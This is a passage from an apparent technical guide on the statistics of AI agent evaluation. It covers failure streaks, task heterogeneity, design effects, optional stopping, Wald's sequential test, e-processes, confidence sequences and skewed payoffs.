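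A zero on a chart can also mislead when the event being studied never occurred. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small language models repeat a simple task in which a tool failed at a controlled rate, from 20% down to 0.01%. Mao measured how much the models wrote about each failure, and expected the explanations to lengthen as failures became rarer and then suddenly shrink. The results were empty at the three rarest rates, which looked like the predicted collapse. But none of the 90 combinations of model and conditions at those rates had recorded a failure. Each had only 50 trials, and at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of no failure in 50 trials is 95%. When Mao forced one failure into each combination, the explanations levelled off at 17 to 19 words under the condition that had seemed to show the collapse.

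Mao calls this the *empty-tail artifact*. The rarest levels of an experiment show zero events because the sample is too small, and on a chart this looks the same as a real absence. Mao was counting failures, but the same problem affects rare successes. Suppose an agent gets 50 attempts at each level of difficulty. A level where it succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of showing zero successes, and a reader could easily mistake that level for the limit of the agent's ability. Printing the upper bound on the success rate, about 6%, beside the zero would help. Mao's remedy isn't available here because no one can force an agent to succeed.

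### When tasks differ

Even a precise average can mislead if the tasks differ widely. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined how success on a benchmark grows with repeated attempts, and traced the pattern to a large share of problems with success rates close to zero. The paper fitted simple curves to the problems' success rates, including the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β).

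Suppose the 2% agent's success rate varies across tasks according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 4.9. The mean is 0.1/5, or 2%. About 61% of the tasks have success rates below 0.1%. Only 6% have rates above 10%, but those tasks account for almost two thirds of the successes.

Now the operator picks one task at random and tries it repeatedly. The first attempt fails with probability 4.9/5, or 98%. That failure makes it slightly more likely that the task is one of the hard ones, so the second attempt fails with probability 5.9/6, or 98.3%. The third fails with probability 6.9/7, and so on. Multiplying the first 149 of these fractions gives a 70% chance that all 149 attempts fail. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives this formula for the chance of no success in repeated attempts. If the operator instead picks a new task at random for each attempt, the chance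 of 149 failures is only 5%.

| How the operator spreads 150 attempts | Chance that a healthy agent fails them all |
|---|---|
| 150 tasks, once each | 5% |
| 30 tasks, 5 times each | 10% |
| 15 tasks, 10 times each | 17% |
| 3 tasks, 50 times each | 47% |
| 1 task, 150 times | 70% |

A long streak of failures on one task is therefore mostly evidence about the task. An agent that can no longer succeed at anything is certain to fail 149 times in a row. That streak is 20 times as likely from this broken agent as from a healthy one if each attempt is at a new task, but only 1.4 times as likely if every attempt is at the same task. More attempts at the same task barely help to tell the two agents apart, because a healthy agent's chance of having no success falls so slowly. By Bay and Yearick's formula for long runs, halving that chance takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 1,024 times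 as many when α = 0.1.

After 100 failures on one task, the chance of success on the next attempt there is 0.1/105, or about 0.1%, while a fresh task still offers 2%. The task's own success rate hasn't changed, but the operator now knows more about it. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, build a method on this idea. They move to the next problem after every failure, and prove that this solves more problems for the same number of attempts than staying with each one until it yields. (A training run faces a related problem with tasks on which every attempt fails, since they give the learner no signal.)

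Real results do split this sharply, at least for agents that succeed more often. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents eight times each on the same 150 software tasks. The weaker agent succeeded in 34% of its runs. It solved 14 tasks in all eight runs and 65 in none. If its chance of success had been 34% on every task, about five tasks would have gone unsolved and probably none would have been solved every time. The stronger agent, which succeeded in 68% of its runs, solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. GPT-6 Astra was even more consistent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), where it tried 50 computer-use tasks five times each and its result differed between runs on only two of them.

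None of these agents has a success rate near 2%, so their results can't confirm the exact shape of the distribution in the example. An operator who has run each task several times can check the shape by counting how many different tasks the successes came from.

### Why repeated attempts count for less

Differences between tasks also affect the estimate of the base rate. Two attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so the second adds less information about the whole pool than an attempt at a new task would. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly results on the same task are related. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. At ρ = 0 the attempts are effectively independent, and at ρ = 1 every attempt at a task has the same result.

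With n attempts at each task, the variance of the estimated average is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, which arises when they interview several people from one household. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. As n grows, that number approaches 1/ρ for each task, so extra attempts at the same task soon add almost nothing to the estimate.

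For a Beta distribution, ρ is 1/(α + β + 1), which is 1/6 in the example. So for estimating the average, any number of attempts at one task is worth at most six attempts at different tasks. If the operator's 200 past attempts were ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, the design effect is 2.5 and they are worth only 80 attempts at different tasks. Bay and Yearick found a much higher ρ, between 0.41 and 0.61, in benchmark records of older Llama models with 10,000 samples per problem. At that level of correlation, the 10,000 samples of one problem were worth about two independent samples.

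Terminal-Bench 2.0's public leaderboard records 52,104 attempts at the benchmark's 89 tasks, with at least five per task by each agent. Treating all the attempts as independent makes the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts that the intervals should be 1.7 to 2 times wider with five attempts per task and the leaderboard's intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.8. With the wider intervals, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents on the leaderboard could be due to chance.

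Milletarì and Kundu show the same problem in a simulation with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. More runs per task kept shrinking this second figure, even though there were still only 20 tasks.

The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related questions. With an equal number of attempts per task, the simplest version calculates the standard error from the spread of the per-task success rates. When successes are rare, the result depends heavily on which tasks they came from. For example, an agent that makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeds four times has an estimated success rate of 2%. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points if the successes came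 from four different tasks, but 2 points, as large as the estimate, if they all came from one. In the second case the operator has seen only one task that the agent can solve, and a pool without that task might have produced no successes.

Clustered errors still assume a bell curve, so they are unreliable with few tasks. D'Oro and colleagues resample the data, drawing tasks at random with replacement and then attempts within each task, and take the interval from the spread of the results. But resampling 100 failures produces only failures, so on its own this method also gives a zero-width interval when there are no successes. A hierarchical model instead estimates every task's rate together with the distribution the rates come from. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes how such a model pulls the estimates for tasks with little data towards the overall average. This suits tasks with only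 a few attempts each, but with four successes in total, the answer will depend a good deal on the distribution the modeller assumed at the start.

Correlation can also come from a shared random seed. Mao used the same seed for all 30 combinations of model and conditions at each failure rate. If this gave all 30 the same sequence of draws, the 90 empty combinations amount to three independent results. The chance of all 90 being empty was then about 92%, compared with 9% with separate draws for each.

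### Choosing a reference period

The operator should estimate the base rate from past attempts with the same model, harness, limits and grader as the streak, and the same rule for excluding crashed attempts. An earlier version of the model may be a poor guide even if its average success rate looks similar. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, before and after further training. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five settings, but the observed rate fell on 16 to 30 tasks in each. Some of those falls will have been due to chance.

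The period should also end on a date chosen independently of the results, such as a model release or the first of a month. Using all attempts before the failure streak biases the estimated success rate upward, because the period then always ends with a success. If that success is the fourth and comes on attempt 200, the raw rate is 4/200, or 2%. The unbiased estimate for a period that ends this way is 3/199, or 1.5%, and at that rate the chance of 149 straight failures is 10%.

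Whether a reference period is long enough depends on how many successes it contains. With k successes, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate: 50% for four successes, 22% for 20 and 10% for 100. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time needs about 5,000 attempts to reach 100 successes, so most operators will have to work with a rough estimate. They can at least check whether their conclusion still holds if the true success rate is at the lower end of the confidence interval. If the reference period had 4 successes in 200 attempts, it would take a streak of 545 failures to conclude that the agent is broken even at that lower rate.

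It also matters whether the agent will keep facing the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can estimate the average on a fixed set of tasks as precisely as needed, but can't remove the uncertainty about tasks outside it. Nguyen ran a small coding agent eight times on the same tasks. It never solved 83 of them and solved ten every time, so all the variation between runs came from the remaining 35. When Nguyen repeated the evaluation, the success rate moved by only 1.17 points. This stability is also why comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks takes fewer attempts.

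### Adjusting for a changed mix of tasks

Suppose a third of the tasks in the reference period were of a kind on which the agent succeeds 5% of the time, and the rest were of a harder kind on which it succeeds 0.5% of the time. The average is 2%. But of the 149 tasks in the streak, only 15 were of the easier kind. The chance that a healthy agent fails them all is

0.95^15 × 0.995^134 ≈ 24%

With the old mix of tasks it would have been 5%. The operator only has to multiply the chance of failure for each task actually attempted, using the rate for its kind in the reference period. (Those rates are even less certain than the overall one, since the same few successes now have to cover two groups.)

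Hospital death rates need a similar adjustment, because hospitals with sicker patients record more deaths. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* calculates the death rate expected for the patients a hospital treated, then the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed. Ellenville Regional Hospital had two deaths among 42 pneumonia patients in 2013, a rate more than double the expected 2.06%. But a hospital with that expected rate and 42 patients a year would have two or more deaths in 21.4% of years. At the same expected rate, the chance of 20 or more deaths among 420 patients would be 0.06%.

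Another method, direct standardization, recalculates every group's average with the same task mix. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does this for two types of robot task, "pick" and "place", by weighting the success rate on each type by that type's share of the benchmark. Two groups with the same rates on each type then get the same overall score, even if their task mixes differed. This works well for comparing two reference periods, but it's useless on a failure streak, because the success rate is zero on every type and the average is therefore zero with any weights.

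Both methods need past results on the kinds of task involved. For a new kind, the operator has to predict the difficulty. *DARE* (2026) does this for coding tasks with a model trained on other benchmarks, then corrects the predictions using the results of two "anchor" agents on the new tasks. The correction adjusts the overall level and spread of the predicted failure rates but keeps the tasks in the same order, so it can't fix a wrong ranking. It would also have little data to use on very hard tasks, because the anchor agents would probably fail almost every time too.

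## Testing a streak without being misled by repeated looks

Suppose a long reference period has established the 2% success rate, and the agent then fails 100 times in a row on fresh tasks. A working agent has a 13% chance of doing that. The operator can't work out from this figure alone how likely it is that the agent has broken, because that also depends on how often a broken agent would produce the same streak.

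### How strongly a streak counts against the agent

An agent that can no longer succeed is certain to fail L times in a row, while a working agent does so with probability 0.98^L. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

1 / 0.98^L = 0.98^(−L)

The likelihood ratio is 7.5 after 100 failures and 20 after 149. To turn it into a probability, the operator needs a *prior*, the probability of a defect before the streak began. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the *posterior* odds. With a 5% prior, the odds of a defect start at 1 to 19. After 100 failures they are 7.5 to 19, a probability of 28%. After 149 failures the probability is 52%.

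| Straight failures | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a defect, 1% prior | 5% prior | 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 3% | 13% | 41% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| 149 | 20 | 17% | 52% | 84% |
| 300 | 429 | 81% | 96% | 99% |

A working agent has less than a 5% chance of reaching the 149-failure threshold, but that doesn't make a defect 95% likely when an agent reaches it. If defects are rare, a good share of the agents with 149 straight failures will be working but unlucky. The prior probability of a defect should come from what the operator knew before the streak, such as how often past updates broke something. An agent that received a new model version the day before the streak should get a higher prior than one that nobody has touched for a month.

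The ratio also depends on the defect being tested for. If the defect would lower the success rate to 0.5%, 100 failures are only 4.6 times as likely from the defective agent as from the healthy one, and 149 failures only 9.6 times. A single success divides this ratio by four, but it rules out a defect that makes success impossible.

### How looking at the results can mislead

Operators usually watch the results arrive and decide as they go whether to run more attempts or raise the alarm, rather than fixing the number of attempts at 149 and testing once. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and with ordinary tests it can push the false alarm rate far above the nominal rate.

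Repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate only when the rule gives the operator a new chance to declare a defect at each look. Suppose the rule, fixed before the first attempt, is "declare a defect if the first 149 attempts all fail". A healthy agent will trigger it 4.9% of the time even if the operator checks the results every minute, because checking doesn't change whether those attempts fail.

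Suppose that after every attempt the operator calculates the probability of so few successes in so many attempts, and declares a defect whenever it is below 5%. This rule also leads to an alarm after 149 straight failures, but it adds more chances for one, such as at attempt 236 if the agent has succeeded only once, or at attempt 313 if it has succeeded only twice. Over 1,000 attempts, a healthy agent sets off this "5%" test about 17% of the time, and the figure rises with more attempts.

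Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this effect for bell-curve data in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). A 5% test's chance of a false positive is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022), Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues trace warnings about the problem back to a 1940 critique of research on extra-sensory perception. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant.

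Evaluations of language models have the same problem. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models answering 2,000 questions, and checked the ranking 200 times as the answers came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked one model above another in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned look, the same methods made this error in 3.3% to 3.6% of runs, so the repeated looks caused the excess.

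A second mistake is to choose the start of the streak after seeing the results. In 1,000 attempts, a working agent with a 2% success rate has a longest failure streak of about 175 on average, and there is a 65% chance of at least one streak of 149 or more. Someone who scrolls back through the log, finds the longest streak and calculates its probability as if it had begun at a chosen point will nearly always find something "surprising". (An alarm that starts counting again after every success has a similar problem, and needs the methods for continuous monitoring.)

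The likelihood ratio can allow for an unknown starting point by averaging over every possible one. Suppose the last 175 of 1,000 attempts failed. If the operator had suspected that a total failure began at the first of those attempts, the ratio would be 34. If the failure was equally likely to begin at any of the 1,000 attempts, the average ratio is only 1.7, because every start before the last success contributes zero. A 5% prior probability of a defect then rises to 8% instead of 64%.

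Stopping at the first win causes a different error, an overestimated success rate. Suppose many operators each run an agent that succeeds on 2% of attempts until it wins once, then divide that one success by the number of attempts. Some get lucky early and record rates of 20% or 50%, which pulls the average recorded rate up to 8%. Someone who took 8% as the base rate would put the chance of 100 straight failures at about 1 in 4,000, when it is really 13%. Dividing total successes by total attempts across all the runs gives an estimate close to 2%.

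The first win is also a poor test of a repair. An agent whose success rate has fallen to 0.5% will win within 139 attempts half the time, so running it until it wins will make almost any repair look successful. If the first win comes after 91 failures, an agent with a 2% success rate and one with a 0.5% rate are about equally likely to produce that result. If the win comes later, the results favour the lower rate.

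Finally, an operator may watch many agents and report the worst. If 20 healthy agents each make 149 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them fails every time. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of agents. An agent must then fail 297 times in a row to raise the alarm.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s, originally for quality control in factories, that allows a decision after every observation. The operator names two success rates in advance, here 2% for a working agent and 0.5% for a defective one, and keeps a running likelihood ratio. Each failure multiplies it by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each success by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The test has two boundaries, set by the acceptable false-alarm rate α and missed-defect rate β:

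- declare a defect when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- declare the agent healthy when it falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise, run another attempt

With both error rates set at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. A streak of 194 failures is enough to declare a defect, and three successes in the first 82 attempts are enough to clear the agent. The actual error rates are only close to 5% because the ratio usually jumps slightly past a boundary instead of landing on it.

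The test takes roughly 340 attempts on average if the rate has fallen to 0.5%, and about 250 if it is still 2%. A fixed-length test with similar error rates needed 600. At $300 per attempt, the sequential test saves around $80,000 to $100,000 on average, although an unlucky run can last longer than 600 attempts. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer attempts on average, whether the true rate is 0.5% or 2%.

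The proof doesn't cover rates in between. If the agent's true rate has fallen to 1%, the evidence drifts slowly in either direction and the test can take a long time. The operator also has to accept one of two verdicts, even if the budget runs out while the evidence is still unclear.

### Evidence as a bet

A newer approach drops the lower boundary and lets the operator stop at any time. Ramdas and colleagues present it as a betting game. Someone who doubts that the agent still succeeds 2% of the time starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every attempt, at odds that are fair if the rate is still 2%. At that rate, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the rate has dropped. The bettor's running wealth, called an *e-process*, measures the strength of that evidence.

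The bettor has to choose a suspected rate in advance. If it is 0.2%, each failure multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.98, or about 1.018, and each success multiplies it by 0.002/0.02, or 0.1. The bet is fair for a working agent because the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.98 × (0.998/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1

These multipliers are again a likelihood ratio, this time for 0.2% against 2%. Ramdas and colleagues explain that if the suspected rate is right, this bet makes the logarithm of the stake grow fastest on average.

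The stake reaches 20 after 165 straight failures. A success cuts the stake by nine tenths, and recovering that loss takes about 127 further failures. If the agent fails 59 times and succeeds on attempt 60, the stake rises to 2.9 and then drops to 0.29. If only failures follow, it reaches 20 at attempt 293.

The operator can check the stake as often as they like and declare a defect as soon as it reaches 20, and the false-alarm rate will be at most 5%. This follows from Ville's inequality. In a fair game, no rule for when to quit can raise a player's expected final stake above the initial 1. If the stake reached 20 more than 5% of the time with a healthy agent, a bettor who quit at 20 would have an expected final stake of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

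This argument covers every possible rule for quitting, so it makes no difference whether the operator stopped because they ran out of money, lost patience, or saw a number they liked. They can also look at an unclear result, run another 200 attempts, and continue from the same stake. With an ordinary test, adding attempts after seeing an unclear result would raise the false-alarm rate.

The rule "declare a defect if the first 149 attempts all fail" is an e-process that bets everything on the agent never succeeding. Each failure multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, so it reaches 20 after 149 failures, and the first success reduces it to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it, because a bettor with no money left can't profit from later evidence, however strong. The 0.2% bet needs 16 more failures to reach 20, but a lucky success leaves some of the stake.

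The suspected rate affects how fast evidence builds up. If the true rate has fallen to 0.2%, the 0.2% bet takes about 220 attempts on average to reach 20. But if it has fallen only to 1%, the stake tends to shrink, and the bet will probably miss the defect. One solution is to put half the stake on 0.2% and half on 1%. It then takes 193 straight failures to reach 20, and the half on 1% can grow when the drop is milder.

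The bettor must choose these amounts before seeing the results. Ramdas and colleagues warn that trying many betting strategies on the same data and reporting only the most profitable one is "e-hacking", and the guarantee no longer applies. Choosing the start of the streak after seeing the results is the same mistake, because it counts winnings from a bet that nobody placed in advance.

E-processes also help when an operator watches several agents. Among 20 agents, the operator can flag one whose stake reaches 400, two that both reach 200, or four that all reach 100. This rule keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged agents below 5%, even if the agents' results are related. They often are, because agents that share servers and graders tend to do badly at the same time.

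The guarantee holds only if the odds are fair, which means a working agent must have at least a 2% chance of success on each attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones. Attempts on fresh tasks drawn at random meet this condition, but repeated attempts at one task may not. If the operator can only establish from the reference data that a working agent succeeds at least 1% of the time, the odds have to be fair at 1%. A bet on a 0.2% success rate then needs 373 straight failures to reach 20.

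### Confidence sequences, and the price of looking

The operator can also use this idea to estimate the success rate. A 95% confidence interval is valid for one look, at a sample size chosen in advance. A 95% *confidence sequence* gives a new interval after every attempt, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. To build one, the operator runs a separate betting game against every possible success rate and keeps each rate for which the bettor's stake has never reached 20.

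Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using older models' results to choose which question to ask next. They found that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than their more sophisticated rules. *CELEUS* (2026) reports a larger gain from a similar method, which prioritizes informative questions and uses predictions for the unanswered ones. It reached a chosen precision with 54% to 62% fewer questions than rival methods. Such predictions will probably help less with an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, since always predicting failure is already right 98% of the time.

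Being able to stop at any moment has a price, and the price rises as the operator commits to less in advance:

| What the operator bets on | Straight failures needed to reject a 2% success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent can no longer succeed | 149 |
| The rate has fallen to 0.2% | 165 |
| Half the stake on 0.2%, half on 1% | 193 |
| All rates from 0% to 100% | 320 |

The last row shows a confidence sequence that spreads the bets over every rate, with extra weight near 0% and 100% (a Beta distribution with α and β both equal to 0.5). After 149 failures, its upper limit for the success rate is 4%, compared with 2% from the rule of three. Ramdas and colleagues similarly report that confidence sequences tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary intervals.

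They also point out that this comparison can be unfair to the newer methods. An ordinary test detects more defects at a fixed number of attempts. But an operator using an e-process can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and so needs, on average, about as many attempts as an ordinary test with the same power, or fewer.

Khosravi and Huo's method, based on e-processes, produced a false claim in only 1.6% of simulated runs with 200 looks, well under the permitted 5%, so it was stricter than it needed to be. On real leaderboard data, with one planned look halfway through, it confirmed at least as many differences between models as the strongest ordinary method on five of six benchmarks. When the planned look came early, the ordinary methods confirmed more.

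### Robot trials and unfinished attempts

When the maximum number of attempts is known, an operator can recover some of the lost efficiency. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test for comparing two robot policies when each trial takes a person's time and ends in success or failure. Before the first trial, a program checks every possible pair of success counts at every stage and marks the pairs at which testing should stop. It spreads the permitted false-alarm risk evenly over the maximum number of trials.

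In simulations with up to 500 trials per policy, STEP kept to its 5% error limit, while a standard fixed-length test exceeded the limit when rerun after every trial. In one comparison, similar to the case of the 2% agent, two policies tried to stack cubes in a simulator. Over 500 trials each, one succeeded 3% of the time and the other never did.

| Test | Trials of each policy before a decision |
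|---|---|
| Wald's test, told both success rates in advance | 135 |
| STEP | 225 |
| E-process | 329 |
| Lai's test, based on a bell-curve approximation | 417 |

With a false-alarm limit of 1%, STEP needed 32% fewer trials here than the e-process. The bell-curve approximation did worst, as expected with so few successes. However, these stopping times come from a single recorded sequence of results, and a different order could have changed them a lot. On two easier tasks, STEP was no faster than the best alternative.

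In the cube-stacking result, STEP needed 225 trials of each policy, or 450 in total, because neither policy's success rate was known in advance. If the operator already knew that a working policy succeeds 3% of the time, 152 straight failures of the other policy would meet the same 1% limit. An operator with a good reference period can therefore avoid most of the trials.

Snyder and colleagues also compared two policies for putting a carrot on a plate with a real robot. After 100 trials each, the success rates were 68% and 76%, and none of the tests reached a decision. They estimated that confirming a gap of that size would take up to about 500 trials. A sequential test can stop early when the difference is large, but a small difference still takes many trials to detect.

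Sequential tests can also work within a single attempt. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) use scores from a verifier, a model that rates each action an agent takes, to try to detect early that an attempt will fail. From past attempts with known outcomes, they estimate how much more likely a series of scores is in a failed attempt than in a successful one. They set the alarm threshold above the highest ratio reached in nearly all past successes. A false alarm means stopping an attempt that would have succeeded.

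HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining several facts. With a false-alarm limit of 40%, the method caught 78% of the failing attempts on these questions and wrongly stopped 31% of the successful ones. The verifier's raw scores caught 84% of the failures but wrongly stopped 60% of the successes. On a set of math problems, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to match that accuracy.

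Sadhuka and colleagues also tried a version of Ville's threshold that can be set without data from past successes. It exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on two of the three datasets in their main comparison, probably because they had only estimated the probabilities behind the ratio. Ville's guarantee assumes fair odds, which estimated probabilities may not give.

The method needs past successes to set its threshold, which is a serious obstacle for an agent with a 2% success rate. By the paper's formula, a 5% false-alarm limit requires at least 116 successes, which would take this agent about 5,800 attempts. A 40% limit requires only eight successes. But if the method then stopped 31% of the attempts that would have succeeded, the agent's success rate would fall from 2% to 1.4%, and its chance of failing 100 times in a row would rise from 13% to 25%. Anyone who installs such a monitor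 therefore has to measure the base rate again.

### Whether stopping rules should matter at all

Many Bayesian statisticians think most of this effort is unnecessary. They appeal to the Stopping Rule Principle, which follows from the posterior depending only on the prior and the likelihood of the data. For a working agent, the likelihood of 149 failures is 0.98^149 whether the operator planned 149 attempts, checked after each one, or stopped because the money ran out. They argue that the operator's intentions shouldn't change the conclusion, because they have no effect on what the agent did.

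*Knowing When to Stop*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, applies this principle to evaluating language models. Its software updates a Bayesian model as results arrive and stops when the estimate is precise enough. In nine test settings, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest success rate in those settings was about 5%, so they don't show how well the method works for an agent with a 2% success rate.

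The principle is correct within limits, and Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned looks do no harm to a Bayesian whose prior expresses real beliefs held before seeing the data. When the hypotheses are two fixed rates, both sides calculate the same number, because the likelihood ratio is also an e-process. A Bayesian who starts with a 5% probability of a defect considers a defect more likely than not once the ratio passes 19. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a healthy agent's ratio ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, however often anyone looks.

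The disagreement is about what happens when the prior is wrong or chosen for convenience. An operator with a 20% prior considers a defect more likely than not after 69 straight failures, but 25% of healthy agents start with a streak at least that long. If a fifth of the agents really are defective, that judgement is reasonable. If only 1% are, an agent with 69 straight failures has about a 4% chance of being defective, so nearly all the alarms will be false. The e-process guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, which is useful when the operator has to convince someone who doesn't share theirs.

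The problem gets worse when the base rate is uncertain and the analyst uses a default prior for mathematical convenience. Ramdas and colleagues say that optional stopping can then mislead Bayesians as well, especially if the prior depends on the sample size. In a simulation in *Knowing When to Stop*, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The paper attributes this to the limited number of observations rather than to a flaw in the model. Still, the simulation shows that a Bayesian interval can fall short of its stated coverage, and the paper distinguishes between guaranteeing that an interval is narrow and guaranteeing that it contains the true value.

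The software has a safeguard for measured success rates below 1%, where this matters most to the 2% agent. It treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it keeps sampling for longer in case a rare success is still to come. The factor of five is an adjustable default and doesn't come from Bayes' rule. An operator who wants a stated limit on false alarms would still have to simulate the whole procedure on a healthy agent or run an e-process alongside it.

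## Judging an agent whose wins differ greatly in size

So far, we have counted every success equally. In practice, an operator may have to compare a policy that occasionally wins a large amount with one that regularly wins a small amount, and the success rate alone can't show which is better.

Suppose policy A earns 1 on every attempt. Policy B is the 2% agent, with each success worth 100 and each failure worth nothing. B's mean payoff is 2, twice that of A. But B has a 55% chance (0.98^30) of earning nothing in 30 attempts, and anyone who compares the two averages will then pick A, the worse policy.

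B's average over 30 attempts is almost never close to its true value. It is 0 in 55% of samples and at least 3.3 in the other 45%, where its mean is 4.4. These errors cancel out over many samples, so the average isn't biased. But when payoffs are skewed to the right, a few samples overshoot by a lot and most of the others fall short, so a single sample will probably be too low.

The ordinary (Wald) 95% interval doesn't give enough warning, since its width is zero when a sample contains no win.

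| Attempts | Chance that B's average is below A's | Chance that B's "95%" interval contains its true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 45% |
| 90 | 16% | 84% |
| 149 | 20% | 80% |
| 350 | 8% | 92% |
| 1,180 | 0.3% | 95% |

(The results get slightly worse between 90 and 149 attempts because one win is enough to keep B's average above 1 for 99 attempts but not for longer.)

### How many attempts skewness demands

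Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For a payoff that is either zero or a fixed amount, it depends only on the success rate:

(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 0.96 / 0.14 ≈ 6.9

According to a rule of thumb from the statistician William Cochran, a sample should be larger than 25 times the squared skewness. For B that is 25 × 47, or about 1,180 attempts. The size of the prize doesn't affect the skewness, so the 2% agent needs as many attempts when each success counts as 1.

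Sugden, Smith and Jones (2000), in *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling*, derived the rule from a formula for how far a sample average departs from the bell curve. They also extended it to intervals that estimate the standard deviation from the sample, which adds 28 to the required sample size. According to Qing and Valliant, in *Extending Cochran's Sample Size Rule to Stratified Simple Random Sampling*, the rule is meant to ensure that a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean at least 94% of the time. Kott and Levine (2024), in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, call the rule crude, and here it doesn't account for which side of the true mean the interval misses on. At 1,180 attempts, B's interval has about the right coverage overall, but it lies entirely below the true mean about four times as often as entirely above it.

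The required number of attempts grows quickly when wins vary in size. Suppose policy C also succeeds on 2% of attempts, but 95% of its successes yield 50 and the other 5% yield 1,050. Its mean is 2, the same as B's. Its skewness is about 30, so the rule gives a minimum of 22,000 attempts. The 1,050 payoff comes once in 1,000 attempts on average, and without it C's mean would be 0.95, worse than A's.

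Cochran's rule, applied to observed payoffs, can't account for a jackpot that hasn't happened yet. If C hasn't hit a jackpot, its results look like those of an agent that wins 50 about 1.9% of the time, and the rule gives a minimum of about 1,240 attempts. There is a 29% chance that C hits no jackpot in that many attempts.

Grouping can reduce the sample size needed. Qing and Valliant describe a tax sample of 3,826 employees in which a few very large amounts pushed the skewness above 9. Simple random sampling would have needed 2,169 employees. Sorting the employees into five groups by amount and sampling each group separately reduced that to 38. An operator who knows in advance which tasks have large prizes can group tasks the same way. But grouping removes only the skewness that comes from differences in prize size. Within a group of equally valuable tasks, the payoffs of an agent that succeeds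 2% of the time still have a skewness of 6.9.

### Why no sample can rule out a rare, enormous win

A policy that has paid exactly 1 on each of 1,000 attempts may always pay 1. It may also pay an extra million once in every 100,000 attempts on average, which would make its mean 11. A policy with that rare prize would still produce these 1,000 results about 99% of the time, so an interval that reliably contains the true mean in both cases must run from 1 to at least 11. If the prize were a trillion, the same results would be just as likely, but the interval would have to reach about 10 million.

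Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that if the payoffs can follow any distribution with a finite mean, no method that gives finite intervals for the mean can guarantee any coverage above zero. Similarly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate across all such distributions has at most a 5% chance of detecting that the mean is different, however large the difference. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, note that the limit on intervals remains even if the variance and every higher moment are finite. Continuing to sample until the results look clear doesn't help either, because the theorem also covers sequential sampling, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

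This describes the worst case. For any one policy with a finite variance, the ordinary interval eventually becomes accurate, but that may take 1,180 attempts or 10 billion, and you can't tell which from the attempts so far.

The limit also applies in only one direction when payoffs can't be negative. A sample can still show that a policy's mean is at least some amount, because an unseen jackpot could only raise it. For example, the betting method for sequential tests needs a little over 800 attempts on average to show that B's mean is above 1, with no assumption about larger wins. But without an upper bound on the payoffs, no number of failures can show that B's mean is below 1.

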